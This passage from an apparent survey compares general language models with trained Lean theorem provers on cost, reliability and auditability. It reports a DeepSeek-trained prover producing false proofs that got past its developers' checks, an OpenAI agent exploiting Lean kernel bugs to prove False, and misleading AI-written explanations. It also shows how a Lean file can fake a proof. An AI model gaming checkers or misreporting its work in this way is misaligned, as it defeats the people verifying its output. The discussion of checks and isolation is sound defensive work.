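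The two kinds of system differ more in upkeep. Requena and colleagues can move AxProverBase to a new version of Lean or Mathlib without retraining anything. The owner of a trained prover has to retrain it, repair its output or stay on the old version. Anyone who rents a general model depends on the vendor, which can raise the price or withdraw the model.

With either kind of system, the user bears the cost of human checking. Checking a proof in Lean costs almost nothing, but someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, as experts did for Tsoukalas and colleagues after each Erdős proof. If an expert charges $100 an hour and spends two hours on a statement, the check costs $200, far more than many of the proofs discussed below cost. A cheaper prover may therefore hardly change the total cost of solving a research problem.

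### Cost per solved problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/p, so

expected cost per solved problem = c / p

A small model can cost less per attempt than a larger one but more per solved problem. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, the average cost per solved problem is $20. If an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 2% of the time, the average is $25.

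The formula also shows how special training can lower the cost of each solved problem. Requena and colleagues compare two DeepSeek models of the same size on algebra problems, the general model R1 and the specially trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Both used a similar number of tokens per problem, but the specially trained model succeeded four times as often. With c about equal and p four times as high, it used about a quarter as many tokens per solved problem. AxProverBase did far better than both with the same average number of tokens, though it ran on a newer model.

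Benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and an average success rate doesn't show how much more the hard ones cost to solve. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and succeeds 50% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the other half. Solving an easy problem then costs $20 on average and solving a hard one costs $1,000, for an overall average of $510. Dividing $10 by the average success rate of 25.5% gives only $39. That is the cost per solved problem of a single pass through the benchmark, which leaves nearly all the hard problems unsolved.

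Most published cost figures are for a single pass. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across five benchmarks, including problems it failed to solve. If the average was about the same on PutnamBench, where it solved 54.7% of problems, each solved problem cost about $23.

### Published costs

The table applies the same division to other systems' PutnamBench results. Moalla and colleagues estimated the dollar figures for h1 and Aleph, including the cost of failed attempts. The hardware figures are budgets, so a system that stops as soon as it finds a proof may use less.

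| System | Weights | Score | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | general | 89.0% | $1.08 | $1.21 |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | general | 54.7% | $12.60 | about $23 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | general | 100% | $17.86 | $17.86 |
| Aleph Prover | fine-tuned | 100% | about $74 | about $74 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained for Lean | 87.9% | 10 H20 GPU-days | 11.4 GPU-days |
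| AlphaProof | trained for Lean | 56.1% | 500 TPU-days | 891 TPU-days |

Aleph and h1 both proved every problem, but h1 did so at about a quarter of Aleph's cost. A specialised system can therefore cost more to run as well as to build.

Seed-Prover 1.5's ten days (240 hours) on an Nvidia H20 chip would cost $240 per problem at an assumed rent of $1 an hour, or $720 at $3 an hour. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, a rented model, h1 reached a similar score for about $1. The gap would still be wide if the assumed rent were far off, though h1 had the advantage of a newer model.

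AlphaProof has two very different published costs. As a helper inside AlphaProof Nexus, it used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, or $60 at $2.18 an hour. The 500 TPU-days per problem in the table are 12,000 hours, which would cost about $26,000 at the same rate. The chips may differ, but the difference in cost comes mainly from the number of hours. The $60 covered quick searches on gaps in a proof, while the larger budget covered attempts at whole problems.

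### Hilbert's token budget

Requena and colleagues say that AxProverBase achieves a single-attempt score on PutnamBench similar to that of Hilbert, which combines a general model with a trained prover, while using about one hundredth as many tokens. However, the token counts they give, 4.2 million for AxProverBase and 1,880 million for Hilbert, differ by a factor of about 450.

Both ratios can be right, because they use different token limits for Hilbert. Hilbert reached its best single-attempt score, 55.9%, at a limit of 1,880 million tokens per problem. It had already matched AxProverBase's 54.7% at roughly 400 million, about 100 times AxProverBase's limit. Raising the limit by another 1.5 billion tokens added only 1.2 percentage points.

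These limits are also well above typical use, since AxProverBase averaged 1.4 million tokens per problem. With each system limited to 1 million tokens, AxProverBase solved about 40% of the problems and Hilbert about 15%.

Hilbert's better-known score of 70% can't be placed on this scale. According to *Hilbert* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, its developers retried problems many times without tracking how much computing they used. Their summary figures for the later single-attempt run cover only successful proofs.

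The ratio of two systems' token counts can also differ from the ratio of their costs, because tokens vary in price. Moalla and colleagues note that, even for one model, an output token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the vendor has cached. About 70% of AxProverBase's tokens were input, but it reused almost none of them from the cache. In a comparison with h1, output tokens accounted for 89% of AxProverBase's cost of $17.39 per problem and 34% of h1's $9.00. Hilbert gets some of its tokens from a prover with 32 billion weights, which is cheap to run. On the miniF2F problems that Hilbert had to split into parts, this prover accounted for 1.3 million of the average 3.6 million tokens. The gap in dollars between Hilbert and AxProverBase could therefore be much smaller than either ratio suggests.

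### Failed searches and subsidised prices

Leaving out failed runs makes a system look less expensive than it is, especially if it fails often. On five Erdős problems, h1 had a success rate of 82.5% and cost $121 counting only successful runs, or $138 counting all runs. The difference is much greater for AlphaProof Nexus, whose full agent solved nine of 353 Erdős statements for a few hundred dollars each. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole survey would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure may be higher, because the agent spent longest on the problems it didn't solve. Ganguly and colleagues also leave unresolved tasks out of their cost chart for one code-verification benchmark, but only three of the 600 tasks were unresolved.

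Prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of computing, because a vendor can sell tokens at a loss to attract customers or charge more to recover the cost of training. Moalla and colleagues multiply recorded token counts by the vendors' published rates, which gives the user's cost but not the vendor's. Outsiders know even less about costs when a company runs its own unreleased model. Leech and colleagues could only narrow the cost of the average result in OpenAI's October release to between $100 and $1,000.

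The token price of a general model may include part of the cost of training it, but the GPU-hours a trained prover uses on a problem do not include any training. A fair comparison of running costs therefore has to add the prover's training cost separately.

### When training a prover pays off

Let F be the cost of building a trained system, and let g and s be the costs per solved problem of the general and specialised systems. Each solved problem saves g − s, so the trained system pays for itself after

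N = F / (g − s)

problems. Take AxProverBase's $23 for g, and suppose that a trained system costs $5 per solved problem and $500,000 to build. The last two numbers are invented, since developers seldom publish what a prover cost to train. The owner breaks even after 500,000 / 18, or about 28,000 solved problems, more than 40 times as many as PutnamBench contains. If retraining for new versions of Lean costs another $90,000 a year, the first 5,000 problems each year only cover the upkeep.

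The break-even point depends heavily on g, the general system's cost per problem. If g falls to $8, the break-even point rises to about 167,000 problems, and at $5 the trained system never pays for itself. The formula applies only if both systems can solve the same problems. A prover that can prove theorems no general model can may be worth building at a loss.

The best reason to train a small model is therefore high volume. A company that verifies software might need thousands of routine proofs every time its code changes, and the savings on each proof would soon cover the cost of training. Speed is another reason, because a tool that suggests the next tactic while someone is typing has to respond almost at once, which rules out a loop that may need 50 rounds.

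A company that can't send its confidential code to a vendor doesn't have to use a specialised model. It can download a general one, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and run it on its own machines. But a small prover needs less hardware. The 8-billion-weight version of Goedel-Prover-V2 takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one good graphics card.

No published measurement from 2026 appears to show a small trained model producing the same results as a general one for less money. The DeepSeek pair comes close, but those models date from 2025.

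The closest 2026 evidence in Lean favours general models. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash with a limit of $14.35 per problem, h1 solved 43 FATE-X problems, compared with a published 34 for the trained prover Leanstral 1.5. With a limit of about $0.30 per problem, the same set-up matched AlphaProof's score of 50 on 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled.

### The falling cost of a result in 2026

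Moalla and colleagues ran successive general models in the same loop, which shows how the cost of a result changed during the year. AlphaProof Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro for its May 2026 results, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a later model.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 66 of the 100 settled conjectures | limit of $25 per problem | limit below $9 per problem |
| FATE-X | 81 solved at $113 per problem | 90 solved at $38 per problem |
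| All six problems from the 2026 olympiad | $54.37 per problem | $8.33 per problem |

The newer model was about three to six times cheaper, and it also solved more problems on FATE-X. Token prices may not have fallen by as much, because a better model can cost less by needing fewer attempts. The two models also come from different companies, so part of the difference may be due to their pricing.

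A newer model can cost more per solved problem than the one it replaces. On FormalQualBench, the set of doctoral-level theorems, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $49.46 per solved theorem, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, cost $43.92. But Opus 4.8 solved 13 theorems and Opus 4.7 only nine, and the extra ones were probably harder.

Trained provers also need less compute than they used to. Seed-Prover 1.0 used 18 GPU-days per problem on PutnamBench and solved 50.4% of the problems, which is about 36 GPU-days per solved problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses 11.4 GPU-days per solved problem, about a third as much. ByteDance had to train new models to achieve this, whereas h1 users can get a similar reduction by switching to a newer general model.

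## Reliability and auditability

As proofs become easier to generate, people can produce more of them than they can read, so they rely more on automatic checks. Lean's kernel is an unusually strong check, but it works only on formal proofs and doesn't verify that a theorem states what its author intended.

### What the kernel guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions in the file and its imported libraries, and from any axioms the proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and anyone who accepts them can believe the formal theorem without reading the proof.

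This assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and AI systems have recently helped find some. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that an OpenAI model helped uncover. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more bugs, which OpenAI reported after having AI systems attack Lean. An OpenAI agent used one of these to construct two separate proofs of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

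A proof written in good faith is unlikely to depend on such a bug, and anyone can recheck it with the repaired kernel. Lean's manual also lists four alternative kernels that come with Lean, two of them formally verified. A false proof would have to pass every kernel people use to check it.

The kernel takes a theorem's statement as given, so people still have to read it. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is an example from researchers who work on building mathematical models from measured data. They wrote their Lean code with Claude Code's help, but compared the formal statements with their original results themselves.

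### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can answer a different question from the one intended. Erdős problem 125 asks whether a certain set of sums has positive density. The full AlphaProof Nexus agent first proved a version about natural density, and people then had to change the statement to use lower density.

These two readings can have opposite answers. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up exactly 1/9 of the numbers up to 99, 999 or 9,999, but close to 5/9 of those up to 1,999 or 19,999. The share never settles, so the set has no natural density, but its lower density is 1/9, which is positive. A system could correctly answer no to the formal question about such a set by showing that the share keeps fluctuating, although the answer to the intended question is yes. For problem 125, the answer was no on both readings, but nobody knew that until the agent proved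 the corrected version.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had to make a similar correction to one part of problem 741, changing "density" to "upper density". They found another mismatch in a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. Their agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that the intended question was about complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for that version, which the agent proved correct.

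Test lemmas, like the ones that checked the first few terms of each OEIS sequence, can catch some of these errors automatically. A definition of the primes that mistakenly included 1 would fail at once. But a definition that excluded only 1 and the larger multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 would give the first 30 primes correctly and then wrongly include 121. Test lemmas also check only the definition of the sequence, so the conjecture about it can still be wrong.

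Experts therefore reviewed the statements of all 44 OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus resolved, and found no misformalisations. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) later ran newer general models in a simple loop on the 492 statements that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted, and Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them. Adamczewski did not re-review the statements and thinks some are probably wrong. A faulty statement is often easier to prove or disprove than the intended one, so some of the 147 results may not settle the original conjecture. The clean review of the earlier 44 suggests that there are few such cases, and the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations, which makes them relatively easy to state correctly.

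### Checking that a proof is genuine

A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem from accepted principles. The simplest way is to add an axiom:

```lean
axiom shortcut (n : Nat) : n = n + 1     -- false, but Lean allows it

theorem two_eq_three : 2 = 3 := shortcut 2

#print axioms two_eq_three               -- lists shortcut
```

This trick is visible in the last line, but others are harder to see. A file can change the meaning of a symbol, redefine a term in the theorem so that it becomes trivial, or use Lean's programming features to insert a theorem that the kernel never checked. Lean's manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. SafeVerify, a separate tool that many AI projects use, is stricter than the second-to-last check but less strict than the last.

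| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The theorem's own proof is complete | A `sorry` or false axiom in a result it relies on |
| List of axioms | Exposes those | Theorems inserted without a kernel check |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | A statement that doesn't mean what it appears to |
| SafeVerify | Compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy | A bug in the kernel |
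| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and can use several kernels | A bug that all of those kernels share |

None of these tools can detect a misformalisation in the trusted copy. They establish that the system proved the statement it was given.

Adamczewski's set-up for OEIS Open shows how much isolation a test of AI agents may need. The agent works in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and only its Lean source code leaves. A second container compiles that code with a clean copy of Lean, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Mathlib. A third container runs SafeVerify. Adamczewski also rechecked Opus 4.8's proofs with Comparator, which rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements all had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. These changes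 lowered the total from 147 to 144.

Strict checks take time. *AXLE* (2026) describes a faster tool that rejects extra axioms but assumes that the kernel has already checked every theorem, on the grounds that AI-written proofs rarely break this assumption. Lean's manual is more cautious and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. A quick check seems reasonable while a system is searching, as long as a strict one follows at the end.

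A weak check is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, because training makes the model more likely to repeat any trick that earns a reward. In 2025, a trained prover from DeepSeek produced false proofs that got past its developers' checks. A participant in a Zulip Chat Archive thread blamed the developers for relying too much on Lean's front end, which reads and compiles a file, instead of checking the finished proof separately.

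Both kinds of system can exploit a faulty checker, since the agent that broke Lean's kernel came from OpenAI and the prover that fooled DeepSeek was trained for Lean. The remedy is also the same for both. Moalla and colleagues run SafeVerify on every proof from h1, as Tsoukalas and colleagues do for AlphaProof Nexus, and Adamczewski and Bloom require Comparator for every entry to their Erdős benchmark. A proof that passes is equally reliable whether a general model or a trained prover wrote it, though a model that often invents theorems will need more attempts.

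### Proofs in ordinary language

Proofs in prose lack this protection. AlphaProof Nexus's failed sketches often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma or relied on invented theorems, but a `sorry` marked each gap. In a prose proof, the same gap might appear as "by a well-known result", and a referee would have to know the literature or search for the theorem to catch it. When OpenAI published its First Proof attempts, it acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

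The largest record of errors so far comes from OpenAI's October 2026 release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, so about 2.4% of the release needed withdrawal or repair within four days. The true error rate is probably higher, because few people could have read much of the release by then. But Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics, so the figure doesn't show that these manuscripts were less reliable than human work.

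The 42% share with Lean proofs is 300 formalised results for the 719 remaining manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It says it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

Even for the formalised results, somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the original problems, because this is the one step that the kernel can't check. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. Some comparisons are easy. For example, the formal statement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake. OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, each with a Lean proof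 and the files needed to check it with Comparator. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, OpenAI marked those statements as reviewed by agents. Such a review can find errors, but the models doing it can also make mistakes.

Manuscripts that rely on one another add a further risk. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's solution depends on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in one could invalidate the solution, just as the sign error did for the two dependent manuscripts.

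Reviewers may not be able to keep up with the research that agents produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes giving groups of coding agents a research area and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in several months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not claim that the rest is correct. A formal proof greatly reduces the work of reviewing but does not eliminate it. OpenAI needed 17 hours to formalise and check its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, and independent mathematicians then had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the claim.

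### Programs, tests and specifications

Tests can miss errors that occur on only a few inputs. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it will pass 256 random tests about 97% of the time. Contest judges catch more errors by choosing difficult inputs, but a program that passes may still be wrong.

Some mathematical benchmarks have the same weakness. Adamczewski describes HorizonMath, which accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. Its developers say that accepted formulas are best treated as conjectures. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses a separate program to check the answers to each problem. Its developers removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

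A formal proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, but the specification may be wrong. This one is meant to describe sorting:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)      -- the output is in order

-- A program that always returns an empty list also qualifies.
theorem empty_sorts : Sorts (fun _ => []) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
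```

The definition doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, so the kernel accepts a proof that a useless program "sorts" every list.

Errors like this are common even in expert-written specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three general coding agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks in Lean. Each task has an English description and a formal specification by a human author. A system writes its own specification and proves it equivalent to the human one, then writes a program and proves that it meets the human specification. The audit found that 80 of the human specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier check that tested the specifications on sample inputs had flagged only 18 tasks.

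The faulty specifications made the agents look worse than they were. In its first run, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that seemed valid for 147 tasks, but proved only 59 of them equivalent to the human versions. In most of the other cases, it reported an error in the human specification or an ambiguity in the English description. The agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work. The scoring method can also be too generous, because two specifications count as equivalent, and the system gets credit, if no program could satisfy either one.

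Ganguly and colleagues' system determined whether the stated properties held in 597 of 600 industrial code verification tasks. A high score like this is not enough to show that the software is reliable, because those properties may be the wrong ones or may leave out something that matters.

### Inspecting the systems themselves

A simple loop leaves a readable log of each version of the proof, Lean's response and the model's notes, so a reader can see which error led to which change. The model's stated reasons are less trustworthy. A model that remembers a proof from its training data can write it out as if discovering it, and the text may not reveal this. In the thread about DeepSeek's false proofs, the same participant suggested that the model's reasoning might have presented the faulty step as legitimate. If so, a reader of that log would have seen the step but not learned that it exploited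 a bug.

Outsiders often don't get the log at all. OpenAI published ten summaries and described them as reasoning traces. Leech and colleagues object to that description because a summary leaves out most of what happened.

A tree search like AlphaProof's can record every tactic it tried, how often it tried each one, and the estimated value of every position. A researcher can search this complete record for a particular event, such as the point where the system abandoned a lemma. But the record contains numbers instead of reasons, so it can't be read as an argument, and it is far too long to read in full. Under the limits in the main AlphaProof Nexus run, an agent could call AlphaProof 15,000 times on one problem, which comes to six million simulations at 400 per call.

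These records matter when people want to know whether a system copied a known solution, how much help it had, or why it failed. They don't affect whether a finished Lean proof is valid.

### Repeating a result

Jiang and colleagues point out that reproducing a result can mean rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, or working out the argument independently. Rebuilding needs only the Lean files and the right versions of Lean and Mathlib, whatever kind of system wrote the files. Dozens of people rebuilt the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the model that helped write it.

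Rerunning the process requires the same model. If the vendor of a rented model updates or withdraws it, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. OpenAI has not released the model behind its October results, so outsiders can't rerun that work at all. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep them unchanged for years. Weights are available for some general models and some trained provers, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Goedel-Prover-V2. They are not available for the fine-tuned Aleph Prover.

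Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run with identical weights may fail where the first succeeded, as most runs did on Erdős problem 152. If each run has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts to repeat a result will all fail about 35% of the time. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the original report was wrong, and a single success is not enough to judge how reliable a system is.

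The CLEVER audit shows similar instability on easier tasks. GPT-5.4 proved its specification equivalent to the human one on 49 tasks with a short prompt and on 56 with a more detailed one. It succeeded with both prompts on 45 tasks and with only one on 15. Some of these differences come from the prompt and others from chance, and one run with each prompt isn't enough to separate them. To make such results easier to interpret, Jiang and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the exact statement, model, tools, computing budget and human interventions along with the proof.

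### Checked proofs and understood proofs

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman would claim to know that OpenAI's results are true only after studying the arguments. Lean is easier to test than a human expert, since anyone can rerun the check with an independent kernel. Still, a successful check doesn't show which idea made the proof work or whether that idea would solve another problem.

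The Riemann hypothesis proof is the extreme case, because Alpöge, who guided the work, has not yet mastered large parts of it. A long proof can be useful before anyone understands it, since other people can safely build on the theorem, but those who want to extend the method have to wait until someone explains it.

General models have an advantage here over provers that produce only tactics, because they can write an explanation beside the proof. But the kernel ignores comments, so a correct proof can come with a false explanation, as happened with Claude Code's comments in the Galois project. Experts need to check explanations in a Lean file as carefully as any other mathematical prose.

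## Arguments about where the trend leads

The best-known argument that general methods will keep winning is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay written before language models could do much mathematics. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computing eventually far outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

### The bitter lesson

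Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that because computing keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use much more of it soon has the advantage. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing, in which case the best way to improve a program is to add what people know about the subject. Sutton argues that this built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge makes the program harder to scale.

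Sutton gives examples from several fields. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and phonemes. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

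Sutton's essay fits the history of competitive programming well, since o3 did better than o1-ioi without most of its hand-written rules. It is a weaker argument against trained provers, because AlphaProof combines search with learning and found its proofs without hand-written strategies, which makes it the kind of system Sutton favours. The chess and Go programs in the essay were specialised too. Sutton predicts that learned methods will beat hand-written ones, which doesn't imply that a model trained for many uses will beat a model trained for one.

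A better argument against trained provers is that they go out of date. A loop improves as soon as its user switches to a better model, while a prover's developers have to train it again. Suppose special training is worth as much as L months of general progress, and takes T months to carry out. The finished prover then leads for about

L − T months

If, hypothetically, L is six months and T is four, the prover's lead lasts two months. If L is less than T, the developers finish a prover that is already behind the newest general model. L may be shrinking as models improve. Nvidia's contest training helped its small model far more than its large one, although the large model also received less of that training.

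Sutton doubts that language models will win in the long run. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that these models use massive computing but also contain a lot of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the definite goal of finding a proof and can work out consequences by computation. AlphaProof, which learned mostly from its own attempts, is closer to what Sutton recommends than a model trained mainly on human text. But developers now also give general models a lot of reinforcement learning, so the difference is one of degree.

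### Specialised training inside general models

One objection is that specialised training continues, but vendors now do it themselves. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for o3 covered programming. The engineer at Galois who used Claude Code to write Lean thought Anthropic probably trains its models on Lean benchmarks. If so, a general model is partly the product of specialised training in several fields, which the vendor has already paid for.

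Scores in code verification are consistent with this. Ganguly and colleagues list earlier results on VERINA, a set of 189 tasks. With 128 attempts per task, general models proved between 10.6% and 19.6%, and trained provers between 15.9% and 24.3%. On NTP4VC, the industrial collection of 600 tasks, no general model got above 1.67% with eight attempts, and no trained prover above 3%. The trained provers had a small lead until Fable 5 resolved nearly every task in both sets. Outsiders can't tell how much of Fable 5's improvement came from training on proofs, better general reasoning or the harness.

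The objection matters little to people who use these models, because they still have one fewer system to build and maintain. It matters more for forecasting. If general models win because vendors train them on a subject, they will replace purpose-built systems only in subjects that vendors think are worth the effort. Mathematics and programming attract vendors because a machine can grade the answers and companies pay for coding tools. Replacement may take much longer in a small field without an automatic checker.

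Some evidence suggests that general ability also transfers. In Srinivasan and Patawar's experiment on patterns in words, a general model could use definitions that Mathlib lacks, but the trained provers mostly couldn't. That difference would be hard to explain if the general model had only memorised more Lean.

### Elaborate harnesses on hard problems

A second objection concerns the word "simple". Ganguly and colleagues write that building an effective agent "takes more than a frontier model and a proof checker". Their agent, EasyProver, proved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six from the 2026 olympiad. These scores don't support the statement, because the team never ran Fable 5 with Lean and no harness, and the much simpler h1 solved all 672 PutnamBench problems with GPT-5.5.

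LEAP's large gain from its harness and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations are better evidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens. They cite an outside estimate that this would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars at list prices. Nobody has reported a small loop proving the same result.

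However, an advantage like this may not last. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Chollet (2026), who introduced it, reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By late July, a harness called Tycho had reached 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho can have a second agent write a program that simulates the game, then use that program for planning. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100% in the main table of ARC Prize's *Results*, and models from Google and Anthropic scored more than 97%. These results suggest that the elaborate harness was ahead by only a few months, although the comparison isn't controlled, since the demonstration games may be easier than those behind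 the main table.

Simple features of a harness can also have a large effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a better result after keeping the reasoning and summarising old text instead of cutting it off. These changes improved the model's memory and were not specific to games. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, replied that a fair comparison requires a standard set-up without vendors' own settings.

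### Purpose-built tools

Simple loops in mathematics also depend on a purpose-built tool, Lean. EasyProver relies heavily on Lean's automation. When an agent reaches a difficult goal, it can try many automatic tactics at once and receive only the one that works. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while all the trials together produced about 30,000 tokens of output. Otherwise, the model would have had to read that output or find the tactic by reasoning.

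The DeepMind claim is about specialised trained systems, so relying on Lean doesn't contradict it. Using a trained prover such as AlphaProof as a tool is harder to reconcile with the claim. AlphaProof was part of the agent that did best on Erdős problem 125. Adding it to the basic loop also improved efficiency on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12, but made little difference on the other four problems in the main comparison.

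In an agent that uses both AlphaProof and Lean, AlphaProof is more likely to be replaced. A better language model might write proofs without AlphaProof's help, but becoming better at proving theorems wouldn't let it replace Lean's reliable check of whether a proof is correct.

### Chess

In chess, specialised systems still have a clear lead. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several systems in 32 games each against eight chess engines of known strength. The paper's own system, Queen, connects a small general language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, so the language model can use the network's internal description of the position.

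| System | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Queen, fully trained | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen, early in training | 1782 |
| Queen, early in training, without Leela's network | 514 |

The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on this scale. Given its lead over Gemini, Queen should score about 95% in games between them, even though it has only about 4 billion weights. Without the specialised network, Queen could hardly play at all. It got the bottom rating, 514, which Bhaskar and colleagues also gave to a model that lost all 32 games. Having the network wasn't enough by itself, since Queen also got 514 when the researchers skipped the training that teaches the language model to read it.

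General models have improved a great deal at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested 13 earlier language models over more than 800 games, and none beat an engine that plays like a human amateur. But engines are improving too: *Chessformer* (2026) describes a new network of 191 million weights that made the engine Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish, another leading engine, had added about 46 points.

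None of this shows how well the latest models play. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run a continuing tournament, described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), but its ratings come from games between language models, so they don't show how far the models are from a chess engine's strength. On an older measure, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the best general model in December 2025 found the right move in fewer than 40% of 100 new positions. Of five people who each tried a sample, the best two scored 75%.

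Cost also favours the engines. Plomecka and colleagues report an average of 7.94 cents per turn across ten games. At that rate, one player's 40 moves would cost about $3.20, while an engine can play them on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. A general model could call Stockfish and play as well as Stockfish does, but that would not replace the specialised system.

### Sudoku and ARC-AGI

Small recursive networks are another success for specialised training. They pass their working through the same layers repeatedly, improving the answer each time. ARC Prize gave its top paper award in 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million weights. The table compares these networks with general models on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and on the first two ARC-AGI tests. In the ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed and has to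 apply the same rule to a new grid.

| System | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 84.1% | about 45% | about 8% |
| Best recursive network, September 2026 | 98.4% | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general | 0% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro, general | not given | 75.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6.2, general | not given | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The second row comes from *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026). The scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro come from *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which warns that they are reference points rather than a controlled comparison. The general models and the networks were tested on different versions of ARC, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2.

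The zero for DeepSeek-R1 is less damaging than it looks. It is an old result, and a general model that can run code doesn't have to solve a Sudoku by reasoning. It can write a short program such as this one:

```python
def solve(g):                      # g lists the 81 cells, with 0 for a blank
    if 0 not in g:
        return g
    i = g.index(0)                 # the first blank cell
    used = {g[j] for j in range(81)
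            if j // 9 == i // 9                 # same row
            or j % 9 == i % 9                   # same column
            or (j // 27 == i // 27
                and j % 9 // 3 == i % 9 // 3)}  # same box
    for d in set(range(1, 10)) - used:
        answer = solve(g[:i] + [d] + g[i + 1:])
        if answer:
            return answer
```

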